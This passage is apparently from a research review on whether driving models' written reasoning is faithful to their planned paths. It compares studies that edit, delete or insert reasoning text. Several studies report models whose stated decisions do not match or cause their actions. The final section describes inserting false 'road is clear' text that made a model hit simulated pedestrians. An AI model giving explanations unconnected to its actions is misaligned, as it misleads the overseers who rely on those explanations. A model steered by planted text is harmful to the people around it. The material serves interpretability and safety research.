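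Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, increased Alpamayo-R1's attention to a vehicle ahead. They added up to 4 to the score q·kⱼ/√d for the image patches showing the vehicle, which multiplies the numerators of their attention weights by up to about 55. At that maximum, patches that originally received 2% of the attention would receive 53%. Across 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, the strongest setting in the last eight layers moved the path by 17 centimetres on average. By comparison, changing only the random numbers from which the action expert starts moved the path by 3.23 metres on average in three test scenes.

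The written reasoning stayed identical throughout, but Prasad and colleagues found that their intervention had never reached the part of the computation that writes the text. The result therefore doesn't show whether the text would respond to the same change. It does show that the path can change without any change in the explanation. The study also lacks a comparison in which the same number of background patches receive the extra attention, so the path may have responded to the disturbance rather than to the vehicle.

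Kim, Son and colleagues compared the reasoning text and the path more directly in Alpamayo-1.5. To shrink the model, they estimated how much each unit of its language model matters to the reasoning and, separately, to the path. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 and then diverged. In the late layers, the units important to the reasoning drew mainly on text, while those important to the path also drew on the images and the car's recent motion.

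They then removed about 40% of the units, keeping those that ranked highest by different criteria. Path error in the table is the ADE of the best of six sampled trajectories. The trace column gives the average negative log-probability that each version assigns to the intact model's reasoning, so a lower number means the version kept more of its ability to write such traces.

| Version of Alpamayo-1.5 | Path error (m) | Trace score (lower is better) | Acceptable answers about driving scenes | Driving score in simulation |
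|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.842 | 0.175 | 73.2% | 0.750 |
| Keeps units important to the text | 1.584 | 0.313 | 30.2% | 0.660 |
| Keeps units important to the path | 1.008 | 0.586 | 37.0% | 0.783 |
| Keeps units important to either | 0.950 | 0.252 | 68.8% | 0.828 |

The version that kept the units for the path scored no better on the questions than the 37.6% a model would get by always answering "yes", yet it drove about as well in simulation as the intact model. The version that kept the units for the text still predicted the original traces fairly well but failed questions about what was in the scene. A model can thus produce fluent reasoning without understanding the scene.

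The separation is incomplete. When Kim, Son and colleagues removed half the units, the version selected for the path lost both abilities, with a path error of 2.822 metres and 1.6% acceptable answers. They suggest that the collapse in reasoning contributed to the worse driving, although removing so many units could have damaged both outputs directly. The simulation scores should also be treated with caution, because two of the three smaller models outscored the intact one. The study compares the units behind the text with those behind the path, but it does not check whether a particular stated reason, such as a pedestrian, matches the units that produced a particular manoeuvre.

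### Behavioural tests or internal evidence?

Mayumu and colleagues argue that behavioural tests suit vision-language-action (VLA) driving models better than gradient or attention maps. Text and trajectory come from separate decoders, so a map computed for one output cannot show whether the other relies on the same parts of the input. Changing the image tests both outputs at once, gives causal evidence, and produces failure rates that a safety engineer can use.

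The argument works against a single heat map but not against internal methods in general. Kim, Son and colleagues computed importance for both outputs and compared them. Setting a feature to its average and rerunning the network is also a causal test. Behavioural tests are simpler, because they require no choice of layer or feature and no guess about what a feature means. The weak match between response and steering in Gagvani and colleagues' planner shows how easily that guess can be wrong.

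But behavioural tests cannot always identify the mechanism. Mayumu and colleagues classify a response as faithful if both the text and the trajectory change when they degrade the image. A car would pass this test even if the pedestrian affected its text and its braking separately. Replacing the text would show that the braking did not depend on it, but that test is also incomplete, because the action expert may be using visual details stored alongside the text.

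To test whether the action expert uses information that the model's written explanation leaves out, a researcher could find two scenes in which the model writes the same sentence and swap only the internal states stored at that sentence's words. If the path changed, the action expert must be using something at those positions that the sentence doesn't state. None of the studies described here has tried this on a driving model.

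## Does the planned path depend on the written reasoning?

Researchers can test whether the planned path depends on the written reasoning without examining the network's internals. They remove the reasoning or change its meaning, then measure the effect on the trajectory. Song and colleagues trained copies of a driving model with and without reasoning and compared how well they planned. Manalu and colleagues edited the text that already trained models had written.

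### Training with and without reasoning

Song and colleagues built the DriveMind dataset from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a standard planning test. DriveMind has about 50,000 samples from 61 kinds of situation, such as standing in traffic and turning across it. Each sample contains images from eight cameras and a text prompt with the car's current motion, recent positions and speeds, and a navigation instruction. The target output is a reasoning trace followed by the car's positions and speeds over the next three seconds.

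GPT-4.1 wrote the traces. Like the writers of other training traces, it had access to what the driver did next when it wrote the driving decision, but it was prompted to use a predictive tone and not to report the known future.

DriveMind keeps each kind of information in a separate block, so Song and colleagues could remove one block at a time and train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on each version. They tested every copy on 200 scenes from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the score penalises collisions, leaving the road, speeding and lack of progress. The table gives results for three-second plans.

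| What the copy had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| Everything except reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| Neither images nor reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, but no record of past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning, but neither past nor current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
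| Reasoning, but no motion data or navigation instruction | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

The copy with neither images nor reasoning planned as well as the copy with both. The result was the same for a second model, LLaVA-1.6, which had an open-loop score of 92.22 with images and reasoning and 93.03 with neither.

The distances in the last column are better evidence than the open-loop scores that two copies plan similar paths. If two paths lie on average 0.33 and 0.32 metres from the human's, they are at most 0.65 metres apart on average. Equal scores alone would be weak evidence, because the score combines pass-or-fail checks and a path that always stayed five metres from the human's could still get full marks.

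The result holds even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross. In these scenes, the copy with everything scored 90.14 open-loop, and the copy without images or reasoning scored 90.81. A waiting car has usually slowed or stopped already, so a model can presumably score well by continuing the car's recent motion.

The drop in the lower rows is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues describe it as catastrophic and take it as a sign that the models depend on motion data and navigation, which they call "textual priors". But the camera images in their printed example show a single moment, so they don't show how fast the car is going, and reasoning about the scene could not fully replace that information. An average error of 2.04 metres is also about what a model would produce if it steered correctly but misjudged its speed by 5 kilometres per hour. The drop shows that the plan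 needs the speed, which is true of any competent planner. The equal scores in the first three rows are more surprising.

Song and colleagues also took the copy trained on everything and changed its input images after training. They replaced the scene with a contradictory one, or cropped the image and added noise, and the plans barely changed in either case. If the reasoning trace describes whatever the images show, the model must sometimes have described the substituted scene and still planned a good path for the original.

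Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, had already found the same shortcut in planners without a language model. When they blanked every camera image in a planner called VAD, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse. Its plans became wildly impractical when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second. A small network that received only the car's motion and a driving command deviated from the human driver's path by 0.35 metres on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD.

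Li and colleagues partly blamed the data, 73.9% of which was driving straight ahead. They also blamed the usual measures, which don't count how often a planned path hits the edge of the road. The small network's paths did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for a planner with cameras. These two criticisms apply less strongly to DriveMind, which contains a larger share of difficult scenes and has a closed-loop score that penalises leaving the road.

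### Disturbing the car's motion data

Song and colleagues then tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and plan with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model generated several answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and reasoning in the required format. The open-loop score of the copy with everything fell from 92.56 to 92.25, so the extra training did not improve its planning.

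Song and colleagues measured how this further-trained copy distributed its attention while it generated the path. In the last layer, 27.0% went to the motion data and navigation, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. They conclude that planning relies almost exclusively on the motion data and navigation. Their figures don't support a claim that strong, because the reasoning received more attention than the motion data and navigation in the shallow layers (17.1% against 11.5%) and the middle layers (21.1% against 17.9%). Attention weights are also poor evidence of what a network uses.

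A more direct test changes the motion data and leaves everything else alone. Song and colleagues told the model that the car was drifting slightly sideways, at a speed of

δ = 0.1 · v

where v is the car's actual speed. They then measured how far the end of the planned path moved to the side:

D = |y′ − y|

Here y is the endpoint's original sideways position and y′ is its sideways position after the change. They reasoned that a planner relying on the scene would ignore or correct such a small error, because the images show the car's true position and heading. They set the largest tolerable deviation at half a lane width. The endpoint moved 8.71 metres for the further-trained copy and 7.58 metres for a version of OmniDrive, both well over a full lane.

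Some movement is reasonable, since a still image can't show that a reading of sideways speed is wrong. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that really drifted sideways at a tenth of that speed would end up 3 metres to the side after three seconds. For drift alone to explain 8.71 metres, the test cars would have to average about 105 kilometres per hour. That is implausible for a test that includes left turns, pick-up zones and stationary traffic, so the models must have exaggerated the error.

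In one example, the car was driving straight, and the decision in the trace was to keep accelerating with minor steering. After the researchers added the drift, the trace remained correct but the path veered far to one side. In another, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. The decision in the trace was still to stay stopped, but the path swerved sideways. The formula gives a stationary car no drift, so this example must have used a different offset or a car that was still creeping. Since the stated decision did not change in either case, something other than the text changed the path.

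In the last test, Song and colleagues kept the car's current state but swapped left and right in its record of past positions, so that a car that had merged from the left appeared to have come from the right. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. In the further-trained copy's outputs, the researchers often found a correct argument for turning left followed by a path turning right. They give no count of these contradictions, and a mirrored history that conflicts with the current state is an unusual input. Still, the failure is striking because the model's text and images both indicated the correct direction.

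In a further experiment, Song and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users in their descriptions of the scene. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the false drift still moved their endpoints by 5.77 and 4.42 metres. GPT-4o, which had no DriveMind training, deviated by 2.55 metres, so fine-tuning on this dataset can't be the only cause.

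### The decoupling hypothesis

Song and colleagues call their explanation the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. It holds that current training produces reasoning as a by-product of learning to drive, and that this reasoning does not carry information from the scene to the plan. They have strong evidence that the models could plan without reasoning. But comparing separately trained copies can't show whether a model that does write its reasons uses them to plan.

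Removing reasoning from the training data produces a different model, which can learn another way to plan, so its score doesn't show whether the original model depends on its written reasoning. Suppose one copy of a driving model learns to brake when its reasoning trace says "slow down", and another, trained without traces, learns to brake when its speed has been falling. The two signals occur together in most recordings, so both copies get the same score, even though changing the first copy's trace would change its braking.

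The tests with false drift and mirrored history avoid this problem because they use finished models. They show that correct text was not enough to keep the path on course when the motion data was wrong. They can't show what the text contributes when the motion data is right. Measuring that requires changing the text in a finished model.

### Editing what the model wrote

Manalu and colleagues altered the written reasoning of four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They chose models in which the reasoning can reach the planner, so the results concern designs in which the path could depend on the text. They left out OmniDrive because, as they describe it, its planning head does not receive the reasoning, and Impromptu because it writes a fixed template with nothing specific to edit.

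The researchers tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. For each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, edited that reasoning, and made the model plan from the edited version.

Two of the edits test whether the model needs any text at all. DELETE removes the reasoning, and FILLER replaces it with filler. The other three keep a readable trace but change its content. SWAP substitutes different reasoning, NEGATE negates the original, and MISTAKE rewrites the decision, for example by telling the car to move in the opposite direction.

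Even an edit that preserves the meaning can move the path, because the model processes different words. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had the model plan from a paraphrase of its own reasoning. They subtracted the change this caused:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

If reversing a decision moves the path 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. Manalu and colleagues also used the same random seed for the paths they compared. This matters for the Alpamayo models because Prasad and colleagues found that new random numbers alone could move Alpamayo-R1's path by metres.

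The subtraction can hide an effect because ADE measures distance and ignores direction. If the paraphrase moved a path 0.4 metres left and the reversed decision moved it 0.4 metres right, the formula would give an effect of zero, even though the two paths would be 0.8 metres apart. The published results give only the difference between the two terms, so readers can't tell how much the paraphrases moved the path.

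To judge whether an effect is large, Manalu and colleagues blanked the model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres. The ratio is

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.19

so the false decision had about 19% of the effect of losing all the images. This was the largest effect that any change of meaning had, in metres or as a percentage. The next table gives the effects in metres.

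| Model and dataset | DELETE | FILLER | SWAP | MISTAKE | NEGATE | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
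| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The 19% can't be read as the text's share of the decision, because blanking the cameras removes every visible object at once and gives the model an input unlike normal driving, whereas the edit changes one stated decision. It would be better to compare the shift with how far the path would move if the model fully followed the edited text, which depends on the manoeuvre. If a trace changes from "nudge right" to "nudge left" and each nudge is half a metre, following the edit fully would move the path by at most one metre, so an average shift of 0.639 metres could be close to the full effect. But if the trace changes from keeping a speed of 10 metres per second to braking firmly to a stop, following it fully would produce an ADE of roughly 14 metres over Alpamayo's planning period. An average over all scenes therefore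 can't show whether the model follows the text closely in small manoeuvres or only weakly in large ones.

### Missing text and changed meaning

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to false text. Averaged over their three rows, DELETE and FILLER had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the meaning had 3.26%. In ORION, rewriting the decision changed the path slightly less than paraphrasing did, so its figure is negative. A passenger who heard ORION announce the opposite manoeuvre would have learned almost nothing about its planned path.

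The reaction to missing text probably doesn't show that these models rely on their reasons. AutoVLA trained on examples that contained either a reasoning trace or a short fixed phrase, so an empty space before the path may be unfamiliar. The edits that changed meaning also differed in their effects on AutoVLA, which can't be seen from the average. On DriveLM, SWAP and NEGATE had almost no effect, but rewriting the decision had 8% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and 10% on the other dataset. AutoVLA's path thus seems to depend a little on the stated decision.

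Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. All three changes to the meaning of the reasoning moved its path, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, but deleting the text moved it only 5 millimetres more than a paraphrase did. The true trace probably repeats information the model already gets from the images and the car's motion. Removing it would therefore change little, while a false trace would conflict with those inputs and shift the path partway towards the false decision. A partial shift does not meet Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness, which requires the path to follow the edited decision.

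Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to a rewritten decision, at 15% of the camera effect, but hardly to the other changes of meaning. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), the newer Alpamayo-1.5 has a different underlying language model, has gone through reinforcement learning, and accepts driving commands such as "turn left in 200m". These differences might matter. A model that has learned to follow written commands might treat an edited reason as another command, so its path would depend on the text even though the model wasn't weighing reasons. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable influence of the written reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5's path.

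### Removing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images, realistically removing objects that a model had named in its reasoning, and had AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models reason and plan again. In every case they checked, the model no longer wrote as if the object were present. This is good evidence that the models based their descriptions on the images.

The planned path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the car's lane. After the edit, the reasoning was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The two planned paths were almost the same.

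This case is evidence against both explanations. The second describes a manoeuvre that the path doesn't include. The first cites a truck, but removing the truck barely changed the path, so the truck probably didn't cause it. The first explanation would therefore fail even the looser standard, which requires an explanation to name the real cause but doesn't require the text to have affected the path. Perhaps the car was already moving over and the planner continued the movement. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred, so the example shows only that they can happen.

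### Stated and actual direction

In their last test, which involves no editing, Manalu and colleagues used a language model to find scenes where a model's reasoning included a definite decision to move left or right. They then checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Scenes in which the path went the stated way | Share | Gap between the median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths |
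|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

For Alpamayo-1.5, the stated direction agreed with the endpoint in 71 of 155 cases, which is slightly under half but within the range expected by chance. If direction were random, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in three. The analysis is also unlikely to have simply swapped left and right, since that would have pushed agreement far below half. This leaves unexplained why the stated direction carries no information about the endpoint.

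The direction in the text may not affect the action expert's path, or many of the stated movements may be too small or too brief to show in the endpoint. The training labels described in *Alpamayo-R1* include an "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift that never crosses a lane line, and an "out-of-lane nudge", after which the car returns to its lane. A car could move left around a parked van, as stated, and be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the 6.4-second path. Its endpoint would then fall on either side by chance.

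A curve in the road could also hide a small movement. Alpamayo-R1 gives its planned positions relative to the car's initial position and heading. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a road that bends right with a radius of 2 kilometres, which looks almost straight, staying in the lane takes the car about 2.3 metres to the right of the straight line along its initial heading. If Manalu and colleagues measured the endpoint from that line, a car that nudged half a metre to the left in its lane would still count as moving right.

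The tiny gap between the median endpoints is consistent with small movements but doesn't prove them. Large movements in both directions would give the same result if they were equally common after "left" and "right". Labelling errors are a less likely cause, because the same labelling procedure produced high agreement for AutoVLA. Looking only at stated turns and lane changes, or measuring each path's greatest distance from the centre of its lane, would distinguish a real disconnect from a poor measure. Until then, 71 of 155 is a reason to doubt Alpamayo-1.5's statements about direction, but it doesn't establish that they are wrong half the time.

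AutoVLA's path matches the direction stated in its text about nine times in ten, but this may be because both follow the navigation instruction the model receives, without either affecting the other. That instruction can tell the model to turn, and the gap of 7 metres suggests that many of the stated movements are full turns. This would explain why AutoVLA's path moves so little when someone changes what the text says. Alpamayo-1.5's path matches its text far less often by this measure but responds more to changes in meaning, so checking agreement alone would give the misleading impression that AutoVLA is the model that acts on its written reasoning.

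## Why do tests of the same model reach opposite verdicts?

When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text, its path moved about 19% as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. Two other 2026 studies of the same model reach firmer but conflicting conclusions. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's written reasoning strongly influences its path, while *CausalDriveBench* reports no measurable influence.

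### One hazard per scene

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene contained one thing relevant to the car's driving: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic. Some pedestrians stood in the lane, and others crossed at 1.5 metres per second, timed either to be in the car's way when it arrived or to have just left its path.

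The researchers knew exactly what each scene contained, so they could check the text against it. They measured how often the text mentioned the hazard, described objects that weren't there, or contradicted itself. Three language models labelled most of these properties by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples. The researchers looked for contradictions by hand.

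The researchers also measured alignment, their term for reasoning-action consistency. They assigned both the text and the planned action to one or more of three classes (accelerate, maintain speed, decelerate) and counted a match if the two shared a class. The rules depend on the car's speed. For example, "maintain speed" counts as accelerating when the car is moving very slowly, because it would have to speed up to reach a normal pace. They averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate the score.

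| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text invents something, with a pedestrian in the lane more than 20 m away | 71.8% | 19.4% |
| Text contradicts itself | 14.3% | under 0.2% |
| Text matches action, 10–20 m from a crossing pedestrian | 94% | 56% |
| Text matches action, 10–20 m from a stopped car blocking the lane | 92% | 13% |

ORION's text was less accurate than Alpamayo-1.5's but matched its driving far better. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo-1.5's low scores to the car slowing early and then creeping towards the hazard while its text still called for slowing down. At 2 to 4 metres per second, Alpamayo-1.5's target speed stayed within 10% of its current speed in all but one of 2,125 measurements, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down. ORION's target speed usually differed by more than that. The two models used different controllers to turn paths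 into speeds, which may explain some of this contrast.

### Matching without causing

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the text affected the path by replacing the text and holding everything else constant. In the Alpamayo models, they replaced the original sentence with a new one and recomputed the model's internal states word by word, as if the model had written the new sentence itself. Before it plans, ORION answers questions by describing the scene, listing important objects and recommending an action, so they replaced all three answers.

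The replacement procedure might itself disturb the path, so as a control the researchers put each model's own text through it. The path did not change in any of 24 experiments, apart from differences of less than 2 millimetres in ORION that probably came from rounding. This shows that the procedure adds no error. But the path would also stay the same if the text never reached the planner, so only a response to different text can show that new text gets there.

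Changing the text changed ORION's planned path, but not in a way that fit the text's meaning. On an empty road with a green light, the researchers inserted a description of a pedestrian blocking the lane and a recommendation to stop. The planned path then reached 0.187 metres farther after three seconds, so the car would have gone slightly faster. Text about an animal in the lane or a red light also lengthened the path. When the simulated car followed these plans, its average speed rose from 6.45 metres per second to more than 8.

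The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of the drive. This shortened the path by 0.437 metres on average, even though ORION recommended maintaining speed in that text. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path by almost as much, 0.429 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's descriptions of this road, nearly doubled the effect to 0.846 metres. Repeating "depicts" three times in each answer made the path slightly longer, while repeating it 150 times made the path 3.7 metres shorter.

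The content of ORION's reasoning therefore does not guide its planned path, although the presence of text still disturbs the planner. The text and path probably match well because both depend on the same images. A visible pedestrian leads the model to write "slow down" and, separately, to plan a slower path. ORION is a clear example of Foutter and colleagues' warning that agreement is not sufficient for faithfulness. This conclusion is fairly secure because Manalu and colleagues found similar results with different edits and recorded scenes.

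ORION's explanations are poor candidates even for the looser definition of faithfulness, because they so often include objects that do not exist.

### Text that slows Alpamayo-1.5

Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned path in the direction the inserted text implied. On the same empty road, a sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened its planned two-second path by 0.391 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.346 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres. All three effects were in the same direction on a second road. Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right direction, but the braking sentences shortened its path by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning.

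They call the effect on Alpamayo-1.5 strong, and it was consistent across repeated runs, but it was not large. If a change in acceleration *a* lasts for *t* seconds, it shifts the car's position by

d = ½ · a · t²

A shift of 0.391 metres after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 metres per second squared, whereas a firm stop takes about 3. The planned trajectory was therefore a little slower than it would otherwise have been, but it did not include a stop for the other car described in the text.

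The effect grew when the researchers inserted the sentence at every step and let the car follow the resulting plans. The car was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. Each new plan started from a lower speed, and the model's record of recent motion showed the car slowing down. A model that tends to continue its recent motion would slow further for that reason alone, so some of the 20.1 metres may come from this tendency rather than directly from the text.

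These results also explain how text can influence a path without matching it. If the images and recent motion favour speeding up, text about braking may reduce the acceleration without making the car slow down. The text has then changed the path, but it still counts as a mismatch in the alignment score.

### Questions about causes, and a test with hidden inputs

*CausalDriveBench* uses recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. It sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. Suppose a car drives through a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle on the shoulder. The light is active, because removing it would change how the car drives. The pedestrian is dormant, because they don't affect the car yet but would if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a distractor, because it could not plausibly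 affect the car at that moment.

An object is active if its absence during the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it is not active now but one realistic movement within half a second could make it active. A language model proposed these labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions built on these labels, such as whether the car would need to brake if someone stepped onto the crossing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo-1.5, did best of the 13 models, answering 70.6% correctly. Random guessing scored 45.8%, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. Answers that the scoring software could not parse counted as wrong, so some of Alpamayo-1.5's errors may be failures to follow the answer format.

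The benchmark also measures how closely each model's planned paths follow the recorded driver's. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and path error was about −0.1. *CausalDriveBench* takes this as evidence that language and planning are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −0.62 to +0.48, so a fairly strong link between good answers and good paths remains possible. A comparison between models also can't show whether a model's text affects its own path.

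A separate test addresses that question more directly, using one scene in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the reasoning of four models, including Alpamayo-1.5, with five incompatible rationales. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crossing, one called for emergency braking at a red light, one for accelerating through the junction, one for turning left and one for turning right. They repeated the test with the images hidden, with the car's motion history hidden, and with both hidden.

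If the path depended strongly on the text, the five rationales should have produced five different paths. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed bunched together in every version of the test, even when the text was almost the only information left. The paths from OpenREAD, another driving model, began to spread out once the images were hidden, and spread further when its motion history was hidden too. The results are plots and short descriptions such as "no effect" and "some effect", with no distances in metres.

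Another part of the benchmark fits poorly with this result. In 1,000 cases, the prompt described a change to the scene and asked for a new path. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in only 34% of them and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%. *CausalDriveBench* treats such a prompt as entering through the same channel as the reasoning. If that is right, the channel does affect the path. The evidence is weak, since random variation between plans could account for some of the changes.

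### Reconciling the results

| Study | Driving scenes | Inserted text | Check on the insertion | Reported effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Two empty simulated roads | Short sentences in the model's usual style | The model's own text, which caused no change | Braking text shortened it by 0.33 to 0.39 m after 2 s |
| *CausalDriveBench* | One recorded junction | Five incompatible rationales | None reported | "No effect" |
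| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded events | Altered versions of the model's own text | The model's own text and a paraphrase | A rewritten decision moved the endpoint 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did, after 6.4 s |

Unfamiliar images could explain some of the disagreement. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 on real driving, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that simulated images probably weaken its vision and make it depend more on text, so they treat the effects they measured as upper bounds. But Manalu and colleagues also found an effect with real images in the model's usual format, so simulation can't be the whole explanation.

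*CausalDriveBench* also gave the model unusual input. NVIDIA specifies frames a tenth of a second apart from two forward and two side cameras, and reports testing the model only in this setting. The benchmark used frames half a second apart and included a rear camera. If unfamiliar input were enough to make the text dominate, the benchmark should also have found an effect.

The car's motion history doesn't explain the disagreement either. Both studies supplied it in their main tests, and the text did not matter more when *CausalDriveBench* withheld it. The scenes were also similar, since one of the simulated roads had a green light and called for driving straight.

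The verdicts more likely differ because of how the text was inserted. Alpamayo's action expert receives the language model's stored internal states, not the words themselves. If researchers changed the words without recomputing those states, the action expert would still be using the old text. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the states and checked them. *CausalDriveBench* reports no such check, and a failed insertion would explain why the path didn't respond to the text even with the images and motion history hidden. OpenREAD did respond to the inserted text, so the insertion worked for that model, but it may not have worked for one with a different design.

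The two studies may also have measured different outputs. *CausalDriveBench* prints prompts for its path questions that ask Alpamayo-1.5 to write a few future positions as text, whereas in normal use the model's action expert computes 64. The prompts also state the car's current speed. If the test with hidden inputs used the same prompts, the model still had the speed when its motion history was hidden, and the path might not have come from the action expert.

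Finally, the studies differ in what they count as an effect. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a consistent shift from the model's normal path, while *CausalDriveBench* looked for five visibly different paths. Extra braking of 0.2 metres per second squared would shorten a three-second path by only 0.9 metres. At 30 kilometres per hour, that path would be about 25 metres long, so the difference could easily be missed on a plot. A left turn or an emergency stop would be visible, so the plots do show that the path did not fully follow the text.

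On a common scale, the two studies that give distances largely agree. The endpoint shift that Manalu and colleagues measured corresponds to a steady change in acceleration of

a = 2 · 2.09 / 6.4² ≈ 0.10 m/s²

This is about half the effect in simulation. The comparison is rough because their edits changed steering as well as speed, but it fits the expectation that simulated images enlarge the effect.

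The evidence best supports the view that Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its path without determining it. *CausalDriveBench* probably found no effect because its measure was too coarse, its rationales were not inserted properly, or both. Repeating the test with the same five rationales, but recomputing the model's internal states and measuring distances in metres, would show which.

### When the text matters more

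A small average can hide large effects in particular scenes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. Alpamayo-1.5's text cited the green light for traffic going straight on, and the model planned to continue through the turn. When the researchers substituted a correct description and a decision to stop, the model planned to slow down. The average distance between the recorded driver's path and the closest of the model's six paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres. The closest new path must therefore have been at least 6.8 metres, on average, from each of the original six.

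They chose this scene as an illustration, but they also corrected the model's text automatically during simulated drives. On 300 difficult clips, collisions fell by 30.4%. They had selected these clips because the uncorrected model strayed far from the recorded path, so a second run would probably have gone somewhat better even without correction. But the correction method also outperformed a simpler way of choosing among several texts, which suggests that the improvement was not all luck.

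Studies of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, also reached conflicting results. Karnik and colleagues corrected false statements in the model's text, such as a claim that the gripper was already holding an object, and its success at tasks hardly changed. But in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the robot an instruction naming the wrong object, then inserted the reasoning that the model writes for the correct instruction. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points.

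The verdicts probably differ because the text adds information in some tests but not in others. Text that says whether the gripper is holding something is redundant, since a camera can show this. In the tasks that Trinh and colleagues used, the same scene allowed ten different goals, and when the instruction was wrong, only the text identified the right one. For Alpamayo-1.5, too, the text may matter most when the images and recent motion leave the right action unclear.

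### A trade-off between faithfulness and robustness

When text influences how a car drives, a listener can learn something from it about what the car will do, but errors in the text can also affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing an obstacle on a simulated road and repeatedly inserting text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but still stopped every time for a car that filled the lane.

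Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the model's visual input when an obstacle looks small, but not when it dominates the view. Four trials per condition are too few to show at what size the effect stops, and the effect may be weaker with real images. The result is still worrying because a pedestrian is a small obstacle, and a false sentence about one would matter.

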